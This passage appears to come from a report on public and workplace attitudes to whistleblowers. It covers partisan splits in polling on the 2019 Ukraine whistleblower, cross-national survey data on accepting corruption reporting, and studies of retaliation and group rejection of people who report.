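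Opinion was divided within days of the complaint becoming public. The Economist/YouGov (2019) polled 1,500 adult citizens and found that 41 percent had a favorable view of the whistleblower, 31 percent had an unfavorable view and 28 percent had no opinion. A larger share, 51 percent, thought it appropriate for intelligence employees to file complaints about a president's actions. Some Americans evidently approved of such complaints in principle but did not view this whistleblower favorably.

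The pollsters also listed ten words and asked which ones people would use for the whistleblower and which they would definitely not use.

| Word | Would use | Would definitely not use |
|---|---|---|
| Honorable | 34% | 20% |
| Patriot | 32% | 18% |
| Hero | 23% | 21% |
| Dishonest | 23% | 23% |
| Traitor | 19% | 31% |
| Coward | 19% | 29% |
| Partisan | 19% | 12% |

These results show more clearly than the Snowden polls that people apply a higher standard to "hero" than to "patriot", because the same people judged both words at the same time. "Partisan" was the only unflattering word on the list that more people accepted than rejected. Someone who believed the whole complaint could still call the whistleblower partisan, because the word is an accusation about motive.

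Marist asked whether the whistleblower's identity should be protected or revealed. In October, 59 percent of adults but only 34 percent of Republicans wanted to protect it (Marist Poll, *Impeachment, Trump, and Trust in Institutions, Oct 2019*, 2019). In a November survey of 1,124 adults, 56 percent wanted to protect it (Michigan Public, *Poll*, 2019). Among Republicans in November, 78 percent wanted to reveal the name, so at most 22 percent wanted to protect it.

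Republican support for protecting the whistleblower's identity had fallen by at least 12 points in about five weeks. The drop is probably too large to be chance, even though each poll included only a few hundred Republicans. Trump had publicly demanded the name during that time, and some of his supporters may have followed his lead. The gap between the parties was now at least 61 points, about four times as wide as the gap over protecting federal whistleblowers in 2020.

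The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of party because the questions differ. Keeping a whistleblower's name secret is a bigger demand than stopping retaliation, and someone might want the name revealed because they believe the accused should be able to face their accuser. The parties hardly differed when another pollster asked whether the whistleblower should testify to Congress in public. Bonn, in *Poll*, reports that 54 percent of Republican voters and 48 percent of Democratic voters said yes in early October.

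Many Democrats thus seem to have wanted the whistleblower to testify publicly and remain anonymous. These wishes could be compatible, since Democrats in Congress were considering whether to disguise the whistleblower's appearance. But the result shows that the party split can look enormous or tiny depending on which decision about the whistleblower a poll covers.

### From party to verdict

Partisan motivated reasoning means judging facts and people by whether they help or hurt one's own political party. Suppose again that Marta's disclosure embarrasses a government minister who approved the heaters, and that Owen supports the minister's party.

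1. Owen notices whose side the disclosure harms. He would prefer it to be false or unimportant, so he examines it more critically than he would a disclosure about the other party.
2. He looks for a motive. On learning that Marta supports the rival party, he decides that she wanted to bring down the minister, and that the minister had acted in good faith.
3. He reaches a verdict. If Marta was playing politics, he can condemn her without having to decide whether the heaters are safe.

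A supporter of the rival party would start with the opposite hope and could reach the opposite verdict from the same documents. Owen may sincerely believe that he would have been just as skeptical whichever party the minister belonged to.

Americans' answers about Ukraine divided along party lines at each of these steps, as polls by ABC News and Marist show.

| Judgment | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
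|---|---|---|---|
| The call was a very or somewhat serious problem | 91% | 32% | ABC News, 2019 |
| Asking a foreign leader to help investigate a rival is unacceptable | 94% | 40% | Marist Poll, October 2019 |
| Trump acted in the interest of his re-election campaign | 91% | 21% | Marist Poll, October 2019 |
| The whistleblower's identity should be protected | 83% | 22% at most | Michigan Public, November 2019 |

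People also disagreed about the whistleblower's motive. In a CBS/YouGov poll that November, 39 percent of Americans thought the whistleblower wanted to damage Trump, and 37 percent thought the aim was to protect US interests. If inferred motives matter in politics as they seemed to in the hospital experiment, disagreement about motive can lead people to disagree about whether the whistleblower is a good person.

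Some Republicans disapproved of what Trump had done but did not side with the person who reported it. In October, 40 percent of Republicans said such a request was unacceptable but only 34 percent would protect the whistleblower, so at least 6 percent held the first view but not the second. They may have thought the request was wrong but too minor to justify an impeachment inquiry, and blamed the whistleblower for starting one.

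None of these polls proves that people reasoned badly. Suppose Owen trusts a minister and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the minister knew about faulty valves, while a supporter of the rival party puts it at 80 percent. Both then read an email that is four times as likely to exist if the minister knew than if he didn't. By the rules of probability, Owen should now believe there is a 50 percent chance that the minister knew, and his opponent about 94 percent. They gave the email the same weight but are still far apart because they started with different opinions of the minister. Researchers need experiments to show that partisanship distorts how people treat evidence.

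### When a critic belongs to the same party

The simplest experiments keep the misconduct the same and change which party benefits. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* describes one by Teas on violations of democratic rules. Participants from both parties objected less when a violation helped their own side and more when it hurt it.

A whistleblower from the accused politician's own party should be harder to dismiss as a partisan. In *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent?*, Filindra and Harbridge-Yong (2020) studied how voters react to criticism from within a party, although the critics in their three experiments were senior politicians. Participants read about a leader's misconduct and rated him. They then learned that a prominent colleague from his party had either defended or criticized him, and rated both men.

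In the first experiment, 1,379 Democrats and Republicans read that a governor from their own party, or the premier of an Australian state, had pardoned a party insider who had broken campaign finance laws. In the second, 1,752 people read about a leader who ordered law enforcement to investigate judges after they ruled against him. A separate group had rated this act as more serious than the pardon. The third used the pardon scenario again with 760 Republicans, some of whom read about Trump and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. The table shows the published warmth ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

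| Leader and misconduct | Leader before colleague's reaction | Leader after defense | Leader after criticism | Colleague who defended | Colleague who criticized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, pardon | 32.5 | 35.0 | 64.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Governor, investigation of judges | 40.4 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 44.9 | 61.8 |
| Trump, pardon | 65.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Filindra and Harbridge-Yong conclude that voters rallied around a leader whom a colleague had criticized over the pardon and that the critic gained nothing. The Australian premier benefited as much as the governor, so party loyalty alone could not explain the effect. The exception was criticism over the investigation of judges, which made participants slightly cooler toward their own party's governor, much warmer toward the critic, and more willing to support the critic in a primary election.

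However, the ratings in the two pardon experiments look wrong. The reported 12-point drop in Trump's rating after McConnell defended him is hard to explain, and McConnell's two ratings almost exactly match Trump's rating before McConnell reacted. Similarly, the governor's colleague scored 31.6 and 30.9, close to the governor's initial 32.5. The paper may have switched the ratings of the leader and the colleague in both experiments. If so, participants did not rally around the leader, and they rated a colleague who criticized a pardon much higher than one who defended it.

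This possibility makes the rally effect poor evidence of how voters treat critics. Under either interpretation, though, criticism did the leader little harm. It never lowered his rating by more than about 5 points and did not significantly reduce his primary support in any experiment. Participants also consistently rated criticism as more appropriate than defense, even when the target was Trump (71.5 to 54.9 on the same scale). They could approve of the criticism without thinking much worse of the leader.

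Even if a critic does gain from speaking out, an employee might not do as well as McConnell. Wellman and colleagues found that observers tolerate moral objections more from people of high rank, and voters expect party leaders to take public positions. On the other hand, a senior politician may hope to replace the leader he criticizes, while an employee usually does not.

### When evidence overcomes party

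Partisans sometimes turn against their own side. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, argues that bias shrinks when there is clear evidence of severe misconduct and no doubt about which party is responsible. Onishi tested this using Partygate, a scandal over gatherings in British government offices during the pandemic. A video about it came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after its release.

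After the video appeared, both governing-party supporters and independents rated the government's handling of the pandemic lower, felt less warmly toward the governing party and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Opposition supporters barely changed their views, probably because their ratings of the government were already too low to fall much further.

This design comes close to a randomized experiment, since nobody chose an interview date with the video in mind. It also involves a real scandal about voters' own party, unlike the story of the fictional governor. But it measured opinions only of the accused, and voters can punish a government over a leaked video and still dislike whoever leaked it.

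The Ukraine case met only part of Onishi's standard. The record of the call left no doubt about who had made the request, but the parties disagreed about how serious it was. In CBS News' *Majority of Americans and Democrats approve of Trump impeachment inquiry*, a September 2019 survey of 2,059 people, seven in 10 Republicans said Trump's dealings with Ukraine were typical of past presidents. Most also believed he had wanted to protect US interests and stop corruption.

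Two other sets of experiments suggest that partisans' response to evidence also depends on the setting. Kim found in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that partisans accepted unwelcome information about as readily as welcome information when nothing provoked an emotional reaction, but less readily in a hostile setting.

Little and Nunnari (2026), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias by varying the order in which people received information. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should reach the same conclusion in any order. But if learning a party's position makes people want a certain answer, learning it before the other facts should influence them more than learning it afterward.

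In the first study, participants learned which party's politicians had endorsed a ballot proposition, either before or after reading about it. Little and Nunnari found no sign of motivated reasoning. In the second, they randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. The assignment affected participants' beliefs more when they knew about it before reading the information, perhaps because they paid closer attention to what supported their side. Having to argue a side seems to have biased people more than knowing their party's position.

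Six in 10 Republicans told CBS News that the impeachment inquiry made them want to defend the president. People who first hear of a whistleblower during an impeachment may already be looking for arguments for one side, and they might have judged the same complaint more fairly at a calmer time.

### Do both parties do it?

The experiments mostly find similar bias in both parties. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong found no consistent difference between Democrats and Republicans. Across 51 experiments that showed people information favorable or unfavorable to their political side, the average bias was almost the same for liberals (a correlation of about 0.24) and conservatives (about 0.26), though few of those experiments involved whistleblowers. The similarity does not extend to every issue. According to PsyPost, Republicans were generally less opposed than Democrats to restrictions on voting by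 mail.

The two parties were also about equally sure of their positions on Trump's impeachment. In Marist Poll's *Impeachment & the 2020 Election, Nov 2019* (2019), 25 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans said new information could change their minds.

But a case that helps Democrats doesn't show how either party would react to one that helps Republicans. In 2023 two federal tax investigators, Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler, told Congress that officials had slowed and weakened an investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. Republicans in Congress praised them and Democrats disputed their account, although Ziegler described himself as a Democrat. The parties had taken the opposite roles in 2019. Because politicians have an interest in attacking or defending a president, their behavior is weak evidence of how voters react.

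Polls about WikiLeaks provide better evidence about voters. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. YouGov measured opinion of WikiLeaks in June 2013 and December 2016. Its net favorability, the share of people with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one, rose from -47 to +27 among Republicans and fell from -3 to -28 among Democrats.

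Both parties changed their opinion in the direction that suited them, and Republicans moved about three times as far as Democrats. Some of the change may have been reasonable, since Democrats had learned that WikiLeaks would publish material from a foreign government's hackers. The hackers were also outsiders, so they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense.

Partisanship may matter much less when a disclosure harms neither party in particular. Democrats and Republicans barely differed over Snowden in most polls from 2013, and the surveillance he exposed had continued under presidents from both parties. An AI lab insider who accuses a company could likewise avoid a partisan split, unless voters come to associate the company, or concern about AI, with one party.

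## Attitudes to whistleblowing across countries

Most of the polls described so far asked Americans about American cases, and opinion elsewhere can differ greatly. In 2016, about three quarters of people in France and Portugal said their society accepted people who report corruption, compared with about 15 percent in Hungary and Lithuania. Such figures are easy to misread, because people can think reporting is right but consider it dangerous or useless, or object to the route the whistleblower chose.

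### Whether people think reporting is right

Australian researchers launched the World Online Whistleblowing Survey in 2012 to compare attitudes between countries. Anyone could fill in the online questionnaire, but in the first stage the polling company Newspoll questioned 1,211 Australians. Of these, 81 percent said that people who reveal inside information about serious wrongdoing deserve protection rather than punishment, according to HR Career's *Australia not an 'anti-dobbing' culture* ("dobbing" is Australian slang for informing on someone). Only 53 percent thought Australian society generally accepted whistleblowing.

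A British survey found a similar gap. The polling company ComRes interviewed 2,000 adults online in October 2012 for Wim Vandekerckhove of the University of Greenwich, as part of an international project on attitudes to whistleblowing. HRreview's *Research reveals public support for whistleblowers* reported that about four in five supported people who reveal serious wrongdoing, but only 47 percent considered whistleblowing acceptable in society.

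At least 28 percent of Australians therefore wanted to protect whistleblowers without believing that their society accepted them. This may be what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think it is rare. If so, a potential whistleblower might keep quiet for fear of disapproval that few people feel. But some respondents may have judged society by how employers treat whistleblowers, in which case they could have been right.

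The gap matters for interpreting the *Global Corruption Barometer*, a series of surveys by the campaign group Transparency International. For the worldwide results, interviewers questioned 162,136 adults in 119 countries between 2014 and 2017. For the edition on Europe and Central Asia, they asked 58,238 people in 42 countries whether they agreed that their society generally accepts people reporting corruption they have seen.

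*People and Corruption* (Pring, 2016) reports that 38 percent agreed overall. Within the European Union, the figure was 58 percent in countries that joined before 2004 and 31 percent in those that joined later. But respondents were describing their society, not their own views. If Hungarians underestimate each other's approval as much as Australians and Britons seem to, far more than 15 percent of them may privately approve. The question also covers a patient who reports a doctor for demanding a bribe. That patient is not a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition and has no conflict of loyalties.

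More recent evidence suggests that support in Australia has lasted. The Australia Institute's *Polling* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,502 people in which 81 percent said whistleblowers make Australia a better place and 3 percent said they make it worse. The survey did not repeat the 2012 questions, so the figures do not establish a trend. Two organizations that campaign for whistleblowers helped develop the survey.

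### Which route people prefer

Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2008), in *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, surveyed 759 social science students in South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students considered a story in which a man who has worked at a company for five years discovers by chance that its sales department has evaded tax by manipulating its accounts. They rated different ways he could report this from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve).

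| Average approval | South Korea | Turkey | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports inside the company | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Reports outside the company | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Gives his name | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Stays anonymous | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Uses official channels | 3.64 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Informally tells someone he trusts | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.31 |
| Number of students | 284 | 230 | 245 |

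Students in all three countries preferred internal reporting and, on average, mildly disapproved of reporting outside the organization. The gap between the two was largest among British students, at 1.59 points, compared with 0.96 in South Korea and 0.84 in Turkey. Anonymity mattered mainly to the South Korean students.

The score for outside reports combines telling the authorities, telling other outside agencies and informing the public. If students felt the same way about informing the public as the participants in the German hospital experiments did, that part alone could account for much of the low score.

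The British students in Park and colleagues' study disapproved of outside reports, yet nine in ten people in the 2012 British survey said whistleblowers should be able to use the media to draw attention to wrongdoing. The different questions may explain the gap. Many survey respondents may have supported going to the media only as a last resort, whereas Park and colleagues asked students what they would think of a man who did so, without indicating that he had tried anything else.

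### Whether people expect reporting to be safe or useful

People who feel a duty to report may still be afraid to do so. In the Barometer survey, more than 80 percent of people in France, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the UK and Portugal said they would feel obliged to report corruption, according to Transparency International's *European citizens want to speak up*. But about half of those in France, the Netherlands and Portugal thought fear of the consequences was the main reason people stay silent. Across all 42 countries, 30 percent gave that reason, while 14 percent said corruption is hard to prove and 12 percent said nothing would be done.

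The fear has some basis. Among people who had reported a bribe to the authorities, nearly two in five said they had suffered for it, and only a third said the authorities had acted against the offender.

Beliefs about whether reporting is acceptable also vary separately from beliefs about whether individuals can achieve anything. In the table, "EU" includes Switzerland and Greenland, and the last column covers former Soviet republics outside the EU.

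| Share of people who said | EU | Countries hoping to join | Former Soviet republics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society accepts reporting | 45% | 31% | 27% |
| Ordinary people can make a difference | 47% | 43% | 31% |
| Nothing people do against corruption is effective | 24% | 25% | 36% |

Countries hoping to join the EU resemble the former Soviet republics in how acceptable people find whistleblowing, but they are close to the EU in how useful people think it is. Many of their citizens apparently think that an individual can help fight corruption but that the neighbors would disapprove.

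In the 2026 Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission, 5 percent of EU citizens said they had experienced or witnessed corruption in the previous year, and 21 percent of those said they had reported it, according to Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026). The share who reported it was 15 percent in 2022, according to the European Commission, and 20 percent in the survey that Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) describe. These surveys usually include about 26,000 people, of whom about 1,300 would have encountered corruption, so the rise since 2022 is probably too large to be due to chance.

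In four candidate countries (Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia), 26 percent of people had encountered corruption in 2026, but only 15 percent of those had reported it. Not knowing where to report cannot explain the difference, because 46 percent of people there and 45 percent in the EU said they knew. Victoria University of Wellington (2018) found that public employees who did not report wrongdoing gave similar reasons in Australia and New Zealand, chiefly that nobody would do anything about it.

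### Do collectivist cultures disapprove of whistleblowing?

A common explanation for national differences is that some cultures are collectivist, meaning that people put their group's goals ahead of their own, while others are individualist. According to this argument, people in collectivist cultures avoid criticizing coworkers because they value harmony, and a disclosure to outsiders shames everyone in the group. Observers would therefore be expected to condemn the whistleblower as disloyal. This explanation applies the fairness-loyalty trade-off to whole countries. Park and colleagues cite several earlier studies in support of it, including a comparison of American and Japanese accounting students.

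The study's own results give little support to the idea that people in collectivist cultures disapprove more of whistleblowing because they see it as a betrayal of the group. South Korea is usually classed as highly collectivist and Britain as highly individualist, and the Korean students approved less than the British of internal reports. But they approved slightly more of reporting outside the company, which on this view should be the greater betrayal.

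Park and colleagues also measured each student's values. Vertical collectivism, the belief that people should sacrifice their own goals for the group and accept its hierarchy, had almost no correlation with approval of internal reports (0.06) or outside reports (-0.01). Students who scored higher on horizontal collectivism, which emphasizes shared goals among equals, approved more of outside reports in South Korea but less in Turkey. Of the 72 such relationships the researchers tested, 21 were statistically significant and only four were at least moderately strong.

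The Korean students averaged 3.57 out of 5 for vertical collectivism, barely above the British average of 3.43, so it would have been a mistake to assume that people held the values attributed to their country.

However, this was not a strong test of the theory. The researchers had to drop 14 of their 24 questions about values because the answers did not fit together. The three remaining questions on vertical collectivism were all about the family, such as whether relatives should stick together whatever the sacrifice. Someone can be devoted to her parents without feeling loyal to her employer. With a better scale, loyalty to coworkers might turn out to matter.

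In the Barometer, acceptance of reporting was about five times as high in Portugal as in Hungary, although Portugal scores as far more collectivist. The best-known measure of individualism, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, runs from roughly 0 for the most collectivist countries to 100 for the most individualist. His long-published scores are 27 for Portugal and 80 for Hungary. Two countries cannot refute a general tendency for acceptance to be lower in collectivist countries, but collectivism does not explain this contrast.

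Collectivism could even favor disclosure. Van Houwelingen and colleagues argue that loyal people may side with a whistleblower when the group they have in mind is society as a whole. Loyalty might lead a Korean student thinking of the nation's taxpayers to approve of a disclosure that another, thinking of the sales department, condemned.

### Trust, legal protection and memories of informers

Distrust of institutions better explains some of the pattern. Where officials commonly take bribes, a report may go to someone who shares the money, which would endanger the reporter and achieve nothing. In Hungary and Lithuania, more than a fifth of households that had used public services had paid a bribe in the previous year, compared with 3 percent or fewer in Germany, Portugal and France. Pring found that countries where people felt less able to fight corruption generally had more bribery and less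 acceptance of reporting. But the Netherlands and Switzerland, whose citizens see relatively little corruption, got only middling scores for acceptance, so trust in institutions does not by itself lead to high acceptance.

Legal protection does not explain well whether people think reporting is acceptable. In 2016, Transparency International complained that Germany was making no progress on a whistleblower law and that Italy's bill had stalled, yet people in both countries were among the most accepting in the EU. The law should matter more for whether people feel safe, but even there a new statute may change little. In 2017, 41 percent of people in Malta cited weak protection as a reason not to report corruption (Transparency International EU, *Fresh Eurobarometer on corruption underlines the poor state of whistleblower protection*, 2017). The EU's whistleblower directive then took effect,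 but in early 2026, 42 percent cited retaliation and insufficient protection (MaltaToday, *67% of Maltese see corruption in building permits sector, highest in EU*).

People may reasonably doubt laws that governments don't enforce or might repeal. All EU countries now have whistleblower laws, but Transparency International still considers protection inadequate everywhere. Slovakia's parliament voted to replace the independent office that protects whistleblowers, according to the civil liberties organization Liberties. The change would have retroactively removed protection from about 100 people who had reported high-level corruption. The Constitutional Court suspended the law in December 2025, and the government promised in March 2026 to repeal it.

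Another explanation is that people who lived under a dictatorship associate reporting with informers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 189,000 informers, about one for every 90 inhabitants. Citizens of such a state learned that a person who reported a colleague was probably serving the police or settling a score. Most of the countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later had been communist, so these memories might explain why acceptance there was 27 points lower than in the older member states.

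The same countries also had more bribery and less trusted courts, which complicates the theory. Portugal is also a problem for the theory, because its people were among the most accepting in Europe even though its dictatorship had a secret police force with many informers until 1974. Comparing eastern with western Germans, who now share laws and national institutions, would be a fairer test, as would comparing people who were adults before 1989 with those born later. Pring's report makes neither comparison.

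### Opinion of Edward Snowden outside the United States

In October 2013, the polling company Angus Reid Global asked Americans, Canadians and Britons whether Snowden was a hero for telling the public about surveillance that threatened their privacy, or a traitor who had endangered Western intelligence work. In the United States, 51 percent chose "hero", compared with 60 percent in Britain and 67 percent in Canada.

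The question had no middle option, which explains why so many more Americans chose "hero" than in some other polls. That does not affect the comparison between countries, because everyone faced the same choice. British and Canadian intelligence agencies worked closely with the NSA, and Snowden's documents exposed some of their activities too, so the difference between countries cannot simply reflect pleasure at a foreign government's embarrassment.

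Loyalty is a plausible reason for the gap. Snowden had broken a promise to the American government, so Americans could see him as disloyal to their own country in a way that Canadians could not. This would fit Pacilli and colleagues' finding that people judge a whistleblower more harshly when the accused group matters to them. Americans also had more reason to fear that the leaks would harm their security.

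Germans had different stakes because they were targets of the surveillance. In a November 2013 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 60 percent called Snowden a hero and 14 percent a criminal. News that the NSA had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone had broken about two weeks earlier. Yet Germans were almost evenly split on giving him asylum, with 46 percent in favor and 48 percent against. Sheltering him, unlike praising him, would have damaged relations with the United States.

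Memories of dictatorship may have made Germans more sympathetic to Snowden. Someone who hated the Stasi's informers could admire a man who exposed a surveillance agency. If so, the effect of such memories depends on whether a disclosure helps the powerful or exposes them.

### Translation, samples and old data

*Understandings of whistleblowing* (Vandekerckhove, Uys et al., 2014) describes cross-cultural research on the subject as a substantial challenge, and language is one reason. The Dutch word for a whistleblower, *klokkenluider*, means "bell-ringer", and the French term, *lanceur d'alerte*, means someone who raises an alarm. The usual Korean term, *naebu gobalja*, is closer to "internal accuser". A poll about whistleblowers in all three languages might measure reactions to the words as much as attitudes to the people.

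Park and colleagues and the Barometer's interviewers partly avoided this by describing what someone did, but the choice of verb still matters. German speakers can *melden* (notify) or *denunzieren* (denounce), and a translator who chose the second would make reporting sound shameful. Researchers usually check translations by having a second person translate the questions back into the original language, but this can miss a difference in tone.

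Samples can also create false differences between countries. Park and colleagues chose students so that the three groups would be similar, but students have little experience of employers, and how they differ from the general population may vary by country. Online recruitment is even riskier. Case IQ, a company that sells software for workplace investigations, surveyed just over 200 people per country and found that 81 percent of Americans but only about 50 percent of Australians had witnessed misconduct at work. In the 2010 survey of US federal employees that Dungan and colleagues analyzed, about 9 percent had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. The questions differed, but the gap between 81 and 9 percent is wide enough to suggest that Case IQ's American sample was unusual.

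Much of the evidence is also old. The students answered in 2006, the Australian and British surveys date from 2012, and the Barometer's figures on acceptance predate the EU directive. The newer Eurobarometers show a modest rise in reporting by people who encounter corruption, but the share of EU citizens who know where to report it barely rose, from 44 percent in 2019 to 45 percent in 2026. Neither figure measures whether Hungarians or Lithuanians have become more accepting of people who report.

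## How colleagues treat whistleblowers whom the public approves of

In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford Hospital in England, complained that senior nurses were making staff falsify emergency waiting times. Some of her colleagues threatened her, and she became so afraid of walking to her car after dark that relatives collected her from work. In 2014 she received a national honor for her services to health care. In most polls, most people support whistleblowers in principle, but a whistleblower's colleagues may not.

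### How many whistleblowers say they suffered retaliation

Retaliation means punishing someone for reporting, whether by firing them or by leaving them out of meetings. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), the largest recent survey, covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46 percent of those who had reported misconduct believed they had suffered retaliation. The rate ranged from 30 percent in Brazil to 74 percent in India. Employees perceived exclusion more often than any other form of retaliation.

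Surveys of US federal employees give lower figures. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 55 percent of employees known to have reported wrongdoing said in 1980 that nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11 percent said that managers had given them credit. *Blowing The Whistle* found that in both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source perceived threats or reprisals. In an Australian survey of 7,663 public servants, published in 2008, 22 percent of whistleblowers said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

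| Survey | Whom the percentage describes | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees, 1992 and 2010 | Known sources of a report | Threats or acts of reprisal | About 33% |
| Australian public servants, 2008 | People who had reported wrongdoing | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 22% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2013 | People who had reported misconduct | Retaliation | 22% |
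| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2018 release | The same | Retaliation | 44% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2022 | The same | Retaliation, after changes to the questions | 53% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, Germany, 2022 | The same | The same | 58% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the difference comes from what employees count as misconduct. In the median country of the 2022 survey, 65 percent of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, while only 11 percent in the 2010 federal survey had seen illegal or wasteful activity. The 2022 medians also show that 72 percent of those who saw misconduct reported it, and 46 percent of those who reported it suffered retaliation. Multiplying the three medians implies that about 22 percent of all employees suffered retaliation. The calculation is rough, but a figure that high suggests that many of the incidents were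 fairly minor.

Whom a survey includes matters just as much. Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report increase in discrimination and whistleblower reprisals* (2019) reports that perceptions of reprisal among federal employees rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, so they are not comparable with the figure of one third for known whistleblowers. They must also include more than respondents' own experiences of reporting, because even if all of the 11 percent who saw wrongdoing in 2010 had reported it under their own names, a third of them would be less than 4 percent of the workforce. Many of the 8.1 percent had probably seen reprisals against somebody else.

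The law defines retaliation more narrowly than most employees would. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* explains that the law for federal employees concerns personnel actions, such as decisions about pay, promotion or removal. Colleagues who stop inviting a whistleblower to lunch have not taken a personnel action. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* likewise asked about the conduct of an "agency official", so even if it showed a low rate of retaliation, hostility from coworkers could still be widespread.

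Formal complaints are far rarer than perceived reprisals. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, counted 2,287 complaints of prohibited personnel practices in the 2022 fiscal year. About 40 percent concerned retaliation against whistleblowers, or roughly one retaliation complaint for every 2,400 federal employees. Many people who suffer reprisals presumably never file a complaint, because they lack proof, want to avoid more trouble or have already left.

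Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The American retaliation rate measured by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative doubled from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), reached 71 percent in 2020 and fell to 53 percent in 2022. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in nine years. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023) says it revised its questions on retaliation and therefore gives no global trend from before 2020.

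All these surveys rely on employees' beliefs about why something happened to them. Someone who misses a promotion after reporting fraud may blame the report when another candidate was better. Someone else may never learn that a manager blocked her promotion in retaliation. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) quotes the Merit Systems Protection Board's own warning about such data: "we cannot use it to state what actually happened". A better estimate would compare whistleblowers with similar employees who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, since some of the employees who kept quiet would also have lost promotions or felt excluded.

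### When groups can refuse to admit a whistleblower

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because researchers can see who rejects whom. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, divided 192 students into 16 "societies" of 12, and each society into groups of three. In each of nine rounds, a computer gave every student a random number of points between 0 and 300. Students then stated how many they had received, and the experimenters paid them according to the number they claimed, so students could earn more by lying.

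Members of a group could see each other's real and stated points. If any member reported the group, everyone who had exaggerated lost three times the amount they had added. Other members lost nothing from the lies, and whoever reported the group gained nothing.

After every third round, the computer removed one member from each group of three. In half of the societies, it assigned the removed students to new places at random. In the other half, a removed student could join a group only if both remaining members approved, and a student whom every group rejected earned nothing for the next three rounds. The members who voted knew each student's average stated points, whether the student had reported anyone, and whether the student had paid a penalty for lying.

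| Candidate | Share of voters who vetoed |
|---|---|
| Had reported others | 70% |
| Had not reported others | 48% |
| Had stated suspiciously high earnings | 30% |
| Had stated lower earnings | 67% |

Voters thus preferred candidates who had probably lied to those who had reported lies. Because admission had to be unanimous, a moderate difference in individual votes could have a large effect on who was admitted. If two remaining members voted independently at these rates, both would accept 9 percent of candidates who had reported someone and 27 percent of those who had not.

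Liars had an obvious reason to keep whistleblowers out, but students who had not lied in the previous three rounds rejected them too. Among these honest voters, the odds of a veto were about twice as high for a candidate who had reported others, after the researchers accounted for the candidate's stated earnings and any penalty. Rejecting a candidate could also lower honest voters' own earnings. Members of a group left with two people could state at most 225 points each, so an honest member's average earnings fell from 150 points a round to about 113.

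The possibility of rejection made students less likely to report lies and more likely to lie. Students who saw a lie reported it 32 percent of the time when the computer assigned places and 17 percent when groups voted. Lying was already more common in the voting societies during the first three rounds, before any vote. From the fourth round on, every member lied every time in about a fifth of the groups in those societies, compared with about 4 percent expected by chance.

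Reuben and Stephenson offer two explanations for the honest voters' behavior. These voters may have known that they would be tempted to lie later, or they may have disliked people who seemed "holier than thou". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also involved lies that harmed nobody in the group, and students might have been more welcoming to someone who had exposed a danger.

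The students in Sommerfeldt's sprinkler study also avoided a colleague who had reported misconduct, but they only imagined the job, whereas Reuben and Stephenson's voters gained or lost real money.

### Close-knit teams and the choice of whom to report

Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, studied how relationships within a team affect reporting. They used the same 2010 survey of US federal employees as Dungan and colleagues and analyzed responses from 2,901 people who knew of wrongdoing by a government employee. Respondents had rated whether "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit.

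| Probability of reporting | Least cohesive team | Most cohesive team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer in the employee's own team | 61% | 48% |
| Wrongdoer outside the team | 42% | 59% |

Employees in close-knit teams were less likely to report a teammate but more likely to report an outsider. Bergemann and Aven think these employees avoid reporting teammates out of loyalty and a wish to protect the team's reputation, and report outsiders more readily because they expect teammates to support them and shield them from retaliation. In the least cohesive teams, employees were more likely to report teammates than outsiders, perhaps because some used reports to hurt a rival.

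Reporting a teammate might itself destroy cooperation, which would produce some of the same pattern. To check this, the researchers excluded whistleblowers who said that colleagues or managers had reacted badly, and separately looked only at those who had stayed anonymous. The pattern remained in both cases. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 American workers read about either a close-knit or a divided team and a wrongdoer inside or outside it.

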